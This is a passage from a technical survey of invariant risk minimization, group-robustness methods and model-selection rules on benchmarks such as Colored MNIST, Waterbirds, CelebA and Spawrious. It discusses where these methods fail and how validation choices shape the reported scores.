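| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM (IRMv1 with unlimited λ) | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

In the first environment, the correct predictions would be 0.946 when the colour agrees and 0.385 when it disagrees. Practical IRM is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. When weighted by how common each case is and how large the prediction is, the two errors cancel exactly. They also cancel in the second environment and in any other with the same share of flipped labels. Adding more training environments therefore doesn't help as long as colour contradicts the label for less than 28% of the images in each. Raising λ makes things worse, since it moves the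 solution from ERM's towards practical IRM's. V-REx would penalise practical IRM's solution, because its losses in the two training environments differ.

The problem affects the test loss but not the accuracy. All three solutions predict the label that the digit indicates, so all three are 90% accurate in every environment. Practical IRM has the worst test loss because it is the least confident when colour and digit disagree. They disagree for 82% of the test images, and the digit is nearly always right when they do. With this loss function, the problem arises only when fewer than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the labels contradict the digit. In the original Colored MNIST, 25% do, and practical IRM finds the digit-only solution.

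Kamath and colleagues then trained real networks on coloured digits, 100 times per method with random settings. With the original proportions, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the counterexample's proportions, the two losses were about equal, so IRM's advantage disappeared but the full failure did not occur. The failure was clearer with a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

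Practical IRM can also fail because data are finite. In three environments where it should learn to rely on the digit, the researchers changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. No useful predictor then made the penalty exactly zero, and with unlimited λ the only solution was to output zero for every image. A moderate λ avoids this, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

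### How many environments, and how different?

The original Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows why the number of environments relative to spurious features matters. In the paper's model, core features have the same relationship with the label everywhere, while d_e other features have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. All features are normally distributed, and the classifier's input is a linear mixture of them. Apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best classifier based on core features alone if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, a classifier that uses the other features satisfies IRM's constraint with a lower loss, so IRM does not select the core-only classifier.

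Suppose, for example, that two spurious features average 1 and 2 for one label in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second, with opposite signs for the other label and the same variance throughout. Each feature's link to the label varies, but their sum averages 3 for the first label in both environments. IRM therefore treats the sum as stable, though its link to the label could reverse in a third environment. Training on a third environment as well would usually show that the sum varies too. But the backgrounds of photographs have many more than two varying features, and few datasets have that many environments.

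Their second result covers nonlinear networks. They construct a classifier that uses only the core features for inputs close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Training inputs outside that region are so rare that they hardly affect the IRM penalty. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of the region's size, fewer than 4 in a million training inputs fall outside it. If the spurious correlations reverse in a sufficiently distant test environment, this classifier is wrong almost every time. Both results extend to V-REx and similar methods.

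This shows that such a classifier exists and scores well on the training objective, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap. In the two-bit model, every combination of digit, colour and label occurs in both training environments, so they overlap completely and leave no unfamiliar region where a classifier could switch to colour.

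Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, add that the size of the differences between environments matters as well as their number. They define a separation γ, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between environments in the average of any spurious feature. In a linear model with normally distributed data, the number of examples needed per environment grows as

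n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions, k of them core, and |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the environments differ along every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. This agrees with the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

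Zhou and colleagues varied γ on coloured digits, using the difference in colour-flip probabilities between training environments as a stand-in. By that measure, the original dataset has a γ of only 0.1. The table gives their test accuracies in a new environment, with worst-group accuracy where they list it:

| γ | Training images | ERM | IRM | Greyscale | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
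| 0 | 2,000 | 82.0% | 83.5% | – | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.4 | 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | – | – |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 88.5% | 90.0% | – | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | – | – |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 94.5% | – | 76.0% | 84.0% |

The greyscale network scores 93%, which would be impossible with 25% of the labels flipped, so these results aren't comparable with the original ones. Worst-group accuracy rises with γ, the difference between the two environments' colour-flip probabilities, as the theory predicts, but it rises almost as much for ERM as for IRM. At γ = 0.8, colour usually matches the label in one environment and usually contradicts it in the other, so the training data already contain the reversal. IRM leads ERM by 7 points at γ = 0 and by 8 points at γ = 0.8. When γ is zero, the environments have the same flip probability, so at least that 7-point lead must come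 from something other than comparing them, perhaps a regularising effect of the penalty.

The same paper shows that a method with enough data may still fail if computing time is limited. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which one predictive direction is hidden among many dimensions, alongside a spurious feature that varies between environments. An exhaustive search finds the direction from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. The construction needs only two environments.

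The result depends on that assumption and concerns specially built worst cases. The difficulty also comes from finding the core feature, and would remain without the spurious one. The result is therefore weak evidence that colour-like features are hard to remove when the core feature is easy to learn. In the researchers' synthetic tests, more varied environments helped most. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features the method identified from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%.

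### Inferring the groups or retraining the last layer

Some methods need neither environments nor recorded colours for training. They train a first network with ERM, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely minority-group members, and give them more weight in a second round. This suits Colored MNIST if the first network follows colour, because its mistakes are then exactly the 15% of training images with mismatched colours. Giving these images 5.7 times the weight of the others would make colour unrelated to the label, leaving the digit as the only useful feature. Any factor between about 1.9 and 17 makes the digit a better predictor than colour, while a larger factor would make it most accurate to predict the opposite of what the colour suggests.

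The method fails if the first network relies on the digit instead of the colour. Its mistakes are then the images with flipped labels, 25% of the total. Giving these three times the weight would make the digit useless for predicting the label, but colour would still match 85% of the labels, so the second network would learn colour. The mistakes alone don't show which feature is spurious. The method of Garg and colleagues has a similar limitation. The first network must also stop training before it memorises the exceptions, or there will be no mistakes left.

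*Last-layer retraining* is based on the possibility that an ERM network may have learned the digit but given it too little weight. It keeps the network's features and refits only the final linear layer, usually on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. In the two-bit model, the best ERM classifier adds a score of ±1.10 for the digit and ±1.73 for the colour, so colour determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. On balanced data, the best score for the digit is still ±1.10, but the score for colour is zero. Refitting one layer takes far less data than training a network, but balancing the dataset requires knowing the colours. Retraining the last layer also can't recover a feature that the network never learned, though on Colored MNIST, learning the digits does lower ERM's logistic loss.

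## How the choice of validation data decides the score

Most training methods have adjustable settings, such as the penalty weight in IRM or the number of training steps. Researchers usually train many networks with different settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data held out from training. On Colored MNIST, this can discard the networks that solved the problem, because on validation data from the training environments a network that classifies by colour scores 85% and one that classifies by digit shape scores 75%. DomainBed's version of the dataset has about 9,333 validation images, which makes the 10-point difference 17 times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to reverse the choice.

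Selecting by a minimum instead of an average does not help unless the minimum is over the right groups:

| Score used to choose the network | Colour only | Digit only | Network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the pooled training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Lowest accuracy in a training environment | 80% | 75% | Colour |
| Worst-class accuracy | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 75% | Digit |
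| Accuracy in the test environment | 10% | 75% | Digit |

The last two scores need extra information, either the colour of every validation image or labelled images from the test environment.

### DomainBed's three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, partly because some earlier papers had chosen their settings by untested heuristics and others had not described the choice, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, which requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They therefore consider a training method incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

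They compared nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, on all seven datasets. For each method and test environment, they drew 20 random combinations of settings and applied three selection rules:

| Rule | What the researcher keeps | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | The network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the pooled training environments | Test images resemble training images |
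| Leave-one-environment-out | The settings with the highest average accuracy on training environments left out one at a time, followed by retraining on all of them | All environments come from one common source |
| Oracle selection | The network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment | Labelled test data are available |

They then repeated the whole study twice with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that their standard errors would include random variation in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

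For oracle selection, "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" checked each network only once, at the end of training, to prevent stopping a run at a favourable moment. It also used separate images for selection and for the reported score. Even so, the paper does not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods, and it asks researchers who use it to disclose that.

### Colored MNIST under the three rules

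The columns show the held-out test environment, described by how often colour matches the label there:

| Selection rule | Method | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training environments | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| Leave one out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
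| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

ERM's 52.0% is an average over nine selected networks, because the search is run separately for each of the three test environments and repeated three times. Six of the networks classify the digit about as accurately as possible and three rely on its colour, so no single network has an accuracy of 52.0%. The lowest figure in a row is also not a worst-environment accuracy, since that would require testing the same network in every environment.

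The first two columns are easy because their training data include the reversed environment, so the digit predicts the label better than colour does in both training and validation. Oracle selection changes these scores by less than one point, and its advantage comes entirely from the third column.

In that column, training-environment validation makes IRM look no better than ERM, and the search range for IRM's penalty weight λ helps explain why. DomainBed draws λ between 0.1 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. In the two-bit model, the colour-only classifier has the lower IRMv1 objective when λ is below about 19, as it is in 38% of draws. About eight of 20 IRM networks should therefore classify by colour, and those get the highest validation scores. The oracle result shows that the same search also produced networks that classify mostly by the digit.

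ERM's rise from 10.0% to 30.0% is harder to interpret, because the classifier that does best on its training data scores 10% in the reversed environment. Oracle selection may have picked networks that had trained poorly or memorised many flipped labels, both of which move a score of 10% towards 50%. Selecting only on accuracy in the reversed environment can also favour a network that predicts the opposite of the label each colour usually had in training, which would score higher there than a perfect digit reader.

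No method beat ERM's average across the seven datasets by more than one point under any selection rule. With oracle selection, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM's lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, and it was 1.8 points behind on the other six datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did well because of a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they do not claim that it cannot be improved on.

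### Why leaving out an environment selects networks near chance

Holding out one of the three environments for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, so IRM has no other environment to compare it with and loses its advantage over ERM.

When the test environment has 90% matching colours, a network trained on the 80% environment does best by following the colour, and it then scores 10% in the reversed environment. A network trained on the reversed environment does best by predicting the opposite of what the colour indicates, and it then scores 20% in the 80% environment. Settings that let the network learn well therefore get an average validation score of 15%, while settings that keep it at chance get 50%. The researcher selects the settings that score 50% and retrains with them, which gives a network near chance.

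| Test environment | Training environments | Validation score, well-trained networks | Validation score, guessing | Expected test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% match | 80%, 10% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% match | 90%, 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% match | 90%, 80% | 85% | 50% | 10% |

The expected average is 36.7%, close to the 34.2% and 36.3% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM and IRM. They report that this rule did worse than training-environment validation on several datasets. For ERM, the difference over all seven datasets was 3.2 points, of which 2.5 came from Colored MNIST, which has too few environments for the rule to work.

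### How sensitive IRM is to its settings

The standard IRM result on the original Colored MNIST depends on an unusual training schedule. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training the network for 501 steps and raising the penalty weight from 1 to 91,257.18 at step 190. The higher value came from a grid search for IRM. The researchers behind V-REx and Fishr used the same set-up, as did Hemati and colleagues for their own methods.

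The grid search must have chosen this value by some criterion other than accuracy on the training environments. In the comparison by Hemati and colleagues, IRM had a training accuracy of 71.0% and ERM 86.4%, so a search for the highest training accuracy would have turned the penalty off. Sharing the schedule probably doesn't favour the later methods over IRM, but it may favour all of them, including IRM, over ERM, which has no penalty to tune.

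With the same settings, IRM's test accuracy fell from 65.6% to 14.3%, and V-REx's from 67.2% to 35.1%, when Hemati and colleagues gave 95% of the images in each training environment the same label. The settings may be only part of the cause. If the common label differs between the two environments, a high digit has label 1 about 98% of the time in one and 14% in the other. The digit then violates IRM's constraint, as colour does, and no choice of λ would fix that. IRM's failures under severe imbalance in experiments by Krueger and colleagues support this explanation.

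### Rules that use only the training environments

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule based on the training environments can always pick the better of two saved networks if the networks disagree about even one image and the test environment can be anything. Their proof uses two hypothetical single-image test environments that favour different networks. In Colored MNIST, the same training data could be paired with a test environment where colour matches the label in 95% of images or one where it matches in 10%, and the better network differs between them. A rule can therefore succeed only if its assumption about how environments differ is correct.

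Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, assume that a good network produces similar features in every environment. They select the network with the lowest value of

0.8 · (classification loss) + 0.2 · (distance between the environments' features)

on validation data from the training environments. With this rule, nine of 12 methods improved in the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, but their scores still ranged only from 9.7% to 15.6%. The construction of the dataset suggests why. Red and green are equally common in every environment, so a network that keeps only the colour has the same mix of features in all of them. What varies is the link between colour and label, which this distance does not measure.

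Liu and colleagues propose a rule that keeps all checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy, then chooses the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable. In 360 runs on two image datasets, the rule improved the average quality of the probabilities in the test environment, while accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The rule could not select a model that classifies by the digit in Colored MNIST, because that model's validation accuracy is 10 points below the best.

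A researcher can also leak test data while designing the selection rule. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, guarded against this by developing a rule on two image datasets and fixing it before testing it on two others. For each test environment, the rule takes 64 combinations of settings and keeps the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy. It then leaves out one training environment at a time and picks the settings with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation across the left-out environments. The rule beat ordinary pooled validation by 0.10 points on average, with an interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better in five test environments and worse in nine.

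An earlier experiment in the same paper used a selection score that gave equal weight to the mean and the minimum across training environments. Test accuracy on product reviews fell by 0.34 points, and the result on images was inconclusive. Zaveri concludes that these rules showed no reliable gain, but does not claim that all such rules fail. Training may still produce good networks that a selection rule misses. In experiments on coloured digits, *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports that selection on a held-out training environment passed over many trained networks with accuracies above 90%.

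Another option is to make validation data that imitate a new environment, which *PEER pressure* (2025) tries to do by altering training images. For Colored MNIST, colouring the validation digits at random would be enough, because a model that relies on colour would then score 50% and one that relies on the digit's shape would score 75%. But this requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

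### Oracle selection in recent papers

Many researchers still use the test environment for validation, which is called oracle selection. *PEER pressure* tuned its main settings that way, and so did *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025). *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) used oracle selection for Colored MNIST but training-environment validation for Office-Home, a collection of photographs and artwork. Oracle selection is understandable for Colored MNIST, because almost every method scores 10% on the hard case with training-environment validation. But oracle results show what a method can reach with labelled test data, while training-environment validation shows what it reaches without them.

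In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat oracle selection as a leak of test data. They measure the leak as the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and training-environment validation. On three test environments of NICO++, a collection of photographs taken in different contexts, the leak was 1.26 points when they chose settings separately for each environment and 0.72 points when one choice had to serve all three. The selection rule matters far more for IRM on the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, where the corresponding difference in DomainBed is 55 points.

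Yu and colleagues also point out that DomainBed's protocol still allows test results to influence the choice of settings. Researchers can choose the range of settings to search after seeing test results, then follow the official procedure within that range.

### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

On benchmarks with groups, researchers often choose a method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this requires group labels. To test what happens without them, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models for SubpopBench, whose 12 datasets cover images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and reran the best with three seeds. Depending on the experiment, group labels were available for both training and validation data, for validation data only, or for neither.

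Without group labels, they replaced worst-group accuracy with worst-class accuracy. Averaged over the methods, this lowered the final worst-group accuracy by less than two points. They also compared scores for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each one lost relative to stopping at the best possible moment:

| Score used to stop training | Mean of six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
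|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

On CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset, average accuracy was a very poor guide to worst-group accuracy, and worst-class accuracy was an almost perfect one. One would expect this if the worst group has a rare label, because a model that seldom predicts that label fails the whole class. But worst-class accuracy can miss a spurious feature that predicts both labels equally well, such as colour in Colored MNIST. The success of worst-class accuracy in SubpopBench is therefore good evidence for using it on datasets where failing groups lower a class's accuracy, but not for spurious correlations in general.

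Ye and colleagues follow the same approach with evidential alignment, a method that aims to improve worst-group accuracy. They reserve half of the validation set for selection, and select by worst-class accuracy when they have no group labels.

Even with good model selection, the methods in SubpopBench helped only with some problems. Without any group labels, ERM averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, and the best method, last-layer retraining, averaged 66.2%. Accuracy improved consistently on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or rare labels. It improved little where an attribute was rare without being tied to a label, and not at all where some attributes were missing from the training data. For spurious correlations, balancing the data while training only the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points over ERM, whereas balancing the data while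 training the features lowered it by 0.3. This supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining that ERM has already learned useful core features.

### What a higher worst-group accuracy can cost

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on a group-balanced test set, but lower worst-case precision. A label's *precision* is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any label.

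A model with higher worst-group accuracy can make less reliable positive predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy people, while another finds 85 and wrongly flags 135. If ill and healthy patients are the two groups, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% with the first model to 85% with the second, but the share of flagged patients who are ill falls from 57% to 39%. Whether the second model is better depends on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. A researcher who selects by worst-group accuracy alone will choose the second model, perhaps without noticing that the choice depends on that judgement.

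### Is group-labelled validation data hidden supervision?

Yu and colleagues argue that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group labels. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method based on generated images, lists separately whether methods use group labels for training or for validation.

Two methods appear both in that list, with group-labelled validation data, and in SubpopBench's results without group labels:

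| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 53.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 73.7% |

The figures come from different implementations, so the differences are only rough estimates. Last-layer retraining also trains on the labelled validation images, so its drop in accuracy is not due to selection alone. But both methods lose much more accuracy on CelebA than on Waterbirds. One likely reason is that the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, which preserves some group information even without group labels, so worst-class accuracy still exposes a model that relies on the background.

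The usual reply is that labelling a small set is often feasible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about environments when they say that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few. This is reasonable when people know the spurious feature and can search for exceptions. Random sampling requires more labelling. At the proportions in the Waterbirds training set, someone would have to check the backgrounds of about 2,000 waterbirds to find 100 on land. If nobody suspects that the background matters, nobody will label it, and labelling more images won't produce the right groups.

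The reply gives a reason to use such labels in practice, but it does not support the claim that a method works without them. Anyone who can get the labels could also train on them, so the fair comparison is with methods that do. In that comparison, Learning from Failure's 77.2% on CelebA looks weak next to last-layer retraining's 88.3%.

### Picking the best of many models

When validation groups are small, even if their labels are correct, a researcher who compares many models and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick a model that did well on the validation images partly by luck.

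MetaShift, one of the datasets in SubpopBench, has 349 validation images, and its smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training data. If the validation set has the same proportions, that group has about 30 validation images. Suppose that 16 models, each trained with different settings, all have a true accuracy of 80% in this group. If their errors are independent, their highest validation score will average about 92%. With 133 images, the size of the smallest Waterbirds validation groups, the average would be about 86%. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

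A separate test set corrects the reported score, but not the choice. The researcher may still have kept a worse model because it was luckier, and a method with more settings to try gets more chances to be lucky on the validation images. Liu and colleagues give a bound that shows what matters. Applied to a single group with n validation images, it says that the measured accuracies of T models are all within

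r = √( ln(2T/α) / (2n) )

of their true values, with a probability of at least 1 − α. The model with the highest score is then at most 2r worse than the truly best one. The bound requires that nobody used the validation images to train the models, and it is often much wider than the typical error. With α = 0.05, doubling the number of models from 16 to 32 increases r by only 5%, whereas having four times as many images in the group halves it.

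## The same test on photographs and large pretrained models

In photographs, backgrounds, objects and people's appearance can take the role that colour plays in Colored MNIST. Besides Waterbirds, researchers use CelebA, MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs, and Spawrious, which contains computer-generated pictures of dogs. In some of these datasets the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation at all:

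| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Link in the training data | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 94% of blond people are women, as are 52% of the others | Blond men, 0.85% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Furniture or object nearby | Each object occurs with only one animal | Dogs on benches, 12% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | Four dog breeds | Background | 97% in one environment, 87% in the other | Each breed on the shared background, 2% |
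| Spawrious, many-to-many | Four dog breeds | Background | Each background occurs with only two breeds | All groups about equal |

Only 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA's training set are blond, so a classifier that used only gender would label everyone "not blond". It would be right for 85% of the photographs and wrong for every blond person. Gender becomes useful when the hair is hard to judge. Suppose a photograph shows hair that is ten times as common among blond people as among others. With the group sizes in *SAGE*, the probability that the person is blond is then 76% for a woman and 17% for a man. A classifier that minimises its average error will label the woman blond and the man not blond, even if their hair looks the same. CelebA is similar in this way to the original Colored MNIST, where the core feature also leaves some doubt about the label.

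In the version of MetaShift that *SAGE* uses, all the training cats are on beds or sofas, and all the training dogs are with benches or bikes. The test pictures show both animals with shelves, which never occur in training. This is a domain shift, and because the test set has only one background, worst-group accuracy is the same as worst-class accuracy. The 81 validation pictures also show shelves, so choosing settings with them is oracle selection. SubpopBench uses a different version of MetaShift, so scores on the two are not comparable.

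For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis on six backgrounds. They discarded pictures whose automatic captions lacked important keywords such as "dog". In the one-to-one version, most training pictures of each breed have a background specific to that breed, and the rest have a background shared by all four. In the easy and hard test sets, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed in training. A classifier that used only the background would score about 94% in training and 0% in these tests.

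In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share another pair. The pairs of backgrounds swap places at test time. During training, the background narrows the choice to two breeds, so a network still has to learn how those two differ from each other, but it doesn't have to learn how they differ from the other two breeds.

### Current scores

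The table combines worst-group accuracies from two 2026 papers, *SAGE* and one by Garg and colleagues, and gives a range where their values differ. Most figures for the older methods are the ones researchers currently compare against, taken from the original papers rather than measured again. ExMap, from 2024, infers groups from heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a network.

| Method | Group labels used | Five-colour digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
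|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.0% | 63.3–73.2% | 40.3–44.6% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 78.5% | 89.9–90.7% | 88.9–89.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, also for retraining | – | 92.1–92.9% | 86.9–88.3% | 72.8% |
| ExMap | None | – | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| Classification tree (Garg) | None | 72.9% | 88.0% | 86.1% | – |
| SAGE | None | – | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

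As on coloured digits, methods that use group labels do much better than ERM. The best methods without group labels now come close to group DRO. On CelebA, SAGE is 3.2 points below the lower group DRO score, or about six of the 180 blond men in the test set.

However, a method without group labels can use outside information. SAGE uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, to cluster the pictures within each label. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate pictures for each cluster, adds more pictures for rare clusters to the training data, and retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated pictures.

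The clusters partly recover the groups. On CelebA, 98% of the people have the majority gender of their cluster, compared with 58% if all images with the same label formed one cluster. On Waterbirds, 94% of the images have the majority background of their cluster, compared with 86% by label alone, so clustering adds only 8 percentage points.

Most of SAGE's improvement on Waterbirds comes from retraining the last layer on generated pictures, which on its own raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 88.6%. Only adding generated pictures to the training data raised it to 77.5%. With other numbers of pictures per cluster, accuracy after retraining dropped to 84.1% or 85.9%, so a user without group labels would still need some way to choose how many to use.

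Small details of last-layer retraining also affect accuracy. *SAGE* reports 62.8% on CelebA after retraining on a single balanced sample of 728 real photographs, far below the 88.3% in the table. Unlike the standard procedure, this experiment did not repeat the sampling or add a penalty on large weights.

### When the training data contain no exceptions

Group labels stop helping when there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, measured worst-group accuracy on the easiest one-to-one version of Spawrious and the hardest many-to-many version:

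| Method | One-to-one, easy | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 35.2% |
| Group DRO | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L | 88.1% | 66.3% |

The one-to-one version includes pictures with a shared background, where only the dog indicates the breed, and group DRO can give those pictures more weight. In the many-to-many version, no weighting of the training groups breaks the link between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds. IRM has the same problem here as on the coloured digits of Galstyan and colleagues, because the link is perfect in both training environments.

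Liu and colleagues illustrate the missing information with a version of Waterbirds that has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The same pictures and numerical labels could equally well define a task of recognising backgrounds. Their method therefore takes a word for the task's subject, such as "bird", and uses CLIP to find the parts of each picture that the word describes. Because this word is the same for every picture, it can't pass on CLIP's own association between waterbirds and water the way "waterbird" could.

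eX2L also uses extra information: a background label for every training picture. It trains one network to recognise the breed and another to recognise the background, and penalises the first for relying on the same image regions as the second. On the many-to-many test, the best of its five forms beat the strongest competing method by 10.9 points, but the standard deviations over three runs were 8.7 and 9.3, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. The other four forms ranged from 38.0% to 64.3%, so the advantage may partly come from choosing the best of five.

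Comparisons with ERM on Spawrious need some care. Lynch and colleagues chose the final splits by how well ERM did on them, so the hard splits are hard for ERM partly by construction. Results also vary greatly between implementations. On the hardest many-to-many version, Lynch and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 58.7% for ERM, while Medina and colleagues measured 77.4% with the same type of network. Medina and colleagues decided when to stop training using a score that included worst-group accuracy, and they may also have started from different ImageNet weights.

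Even 58.7% is far higher than a classifier using only the background would score. In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, ERM's average accuracy on the one-to-one tests was between 71% and 78%, although such a classifier would score 0% on the hard version. They found that the errors followed the background. In the hard test, networks most often mistook dachshunds for labradors, whose usual background the dachshunds now had. So these networks used the background, but relied on it much less than networks trained on Colored MNIST rely on colour.

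### Faults in Waterbirds and CelebA

Two kinds of labels in Waterbirds are sometimes wrong, and the first is the background label. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) tested a method that infers groups from the pictures and then applies group DRO. Waterbirds was the only dataset in the comparison where this method did better than group DRO with the official groups. The researchers suspect the official labels are the reason, since some pictures labelled as water backgrounds mostly show vegetation or sand. A group that contains such pictures mixes typical examples with exceptions.

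Some bird labels are wrong as well. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version of the source photographs that omits 252 pictures, about 2% of the collection, because the birds belonged to none of the dataset's 200 species. Confusing two species of gull would not change a label in Waterbirds, but three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". At about 59 pictures per species, they make up nearly 7% of the pictures labelled as waterbirds, so a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the two waterbird groups.

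The best scores on Waterbirds are already close to 93%. A network can exceed that by learning the dataset's labelling errors, because the same species are mislabelled throughout. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the label errors are random, so a shape-only classifier has a firm ceiling of 75%. Correcting the Waterbirds labels would remove the benefit of learning the errors, and would probably raise the scores of classifiers that generalise from other landbirds. Scores on the corrected and original versions should be ranked separately.

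Both datasets also have very few training examples in their smallest groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that leading methods failed badly when the researchers changed only which minority examples were in the training and test sets. A high score on the standard split may therefore depend on how similar its training and test minority examples are.

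CelebA's gender attribute has two values and describes how a person looks in a photograph, so it can't represent how that person identifies. It stands for a mixture of face shape, make-up, hairstyle and clothing, so an experimenter can't replace it as they could a background. A model may also use only some of the features in that mixture. Heatmaps from Garg and colleagues showed that their model relied on the eyes, cheeks and mouth for blond people who were easy to classify, and on the hair for those who were difficult. CelebA is therefore useful for finding a group that a model fails, but less suitable for identifying the visual cue responsible.

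### How much comes from ImageNet

Most networks in these comparisons have already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They start with features for recognising animals, which networks trained on coloured digits usually lack. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, without group labels, which gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Worst-group accuracy, trained from scratch | Waterbirds | CelebA |
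|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced by label | 31.6% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

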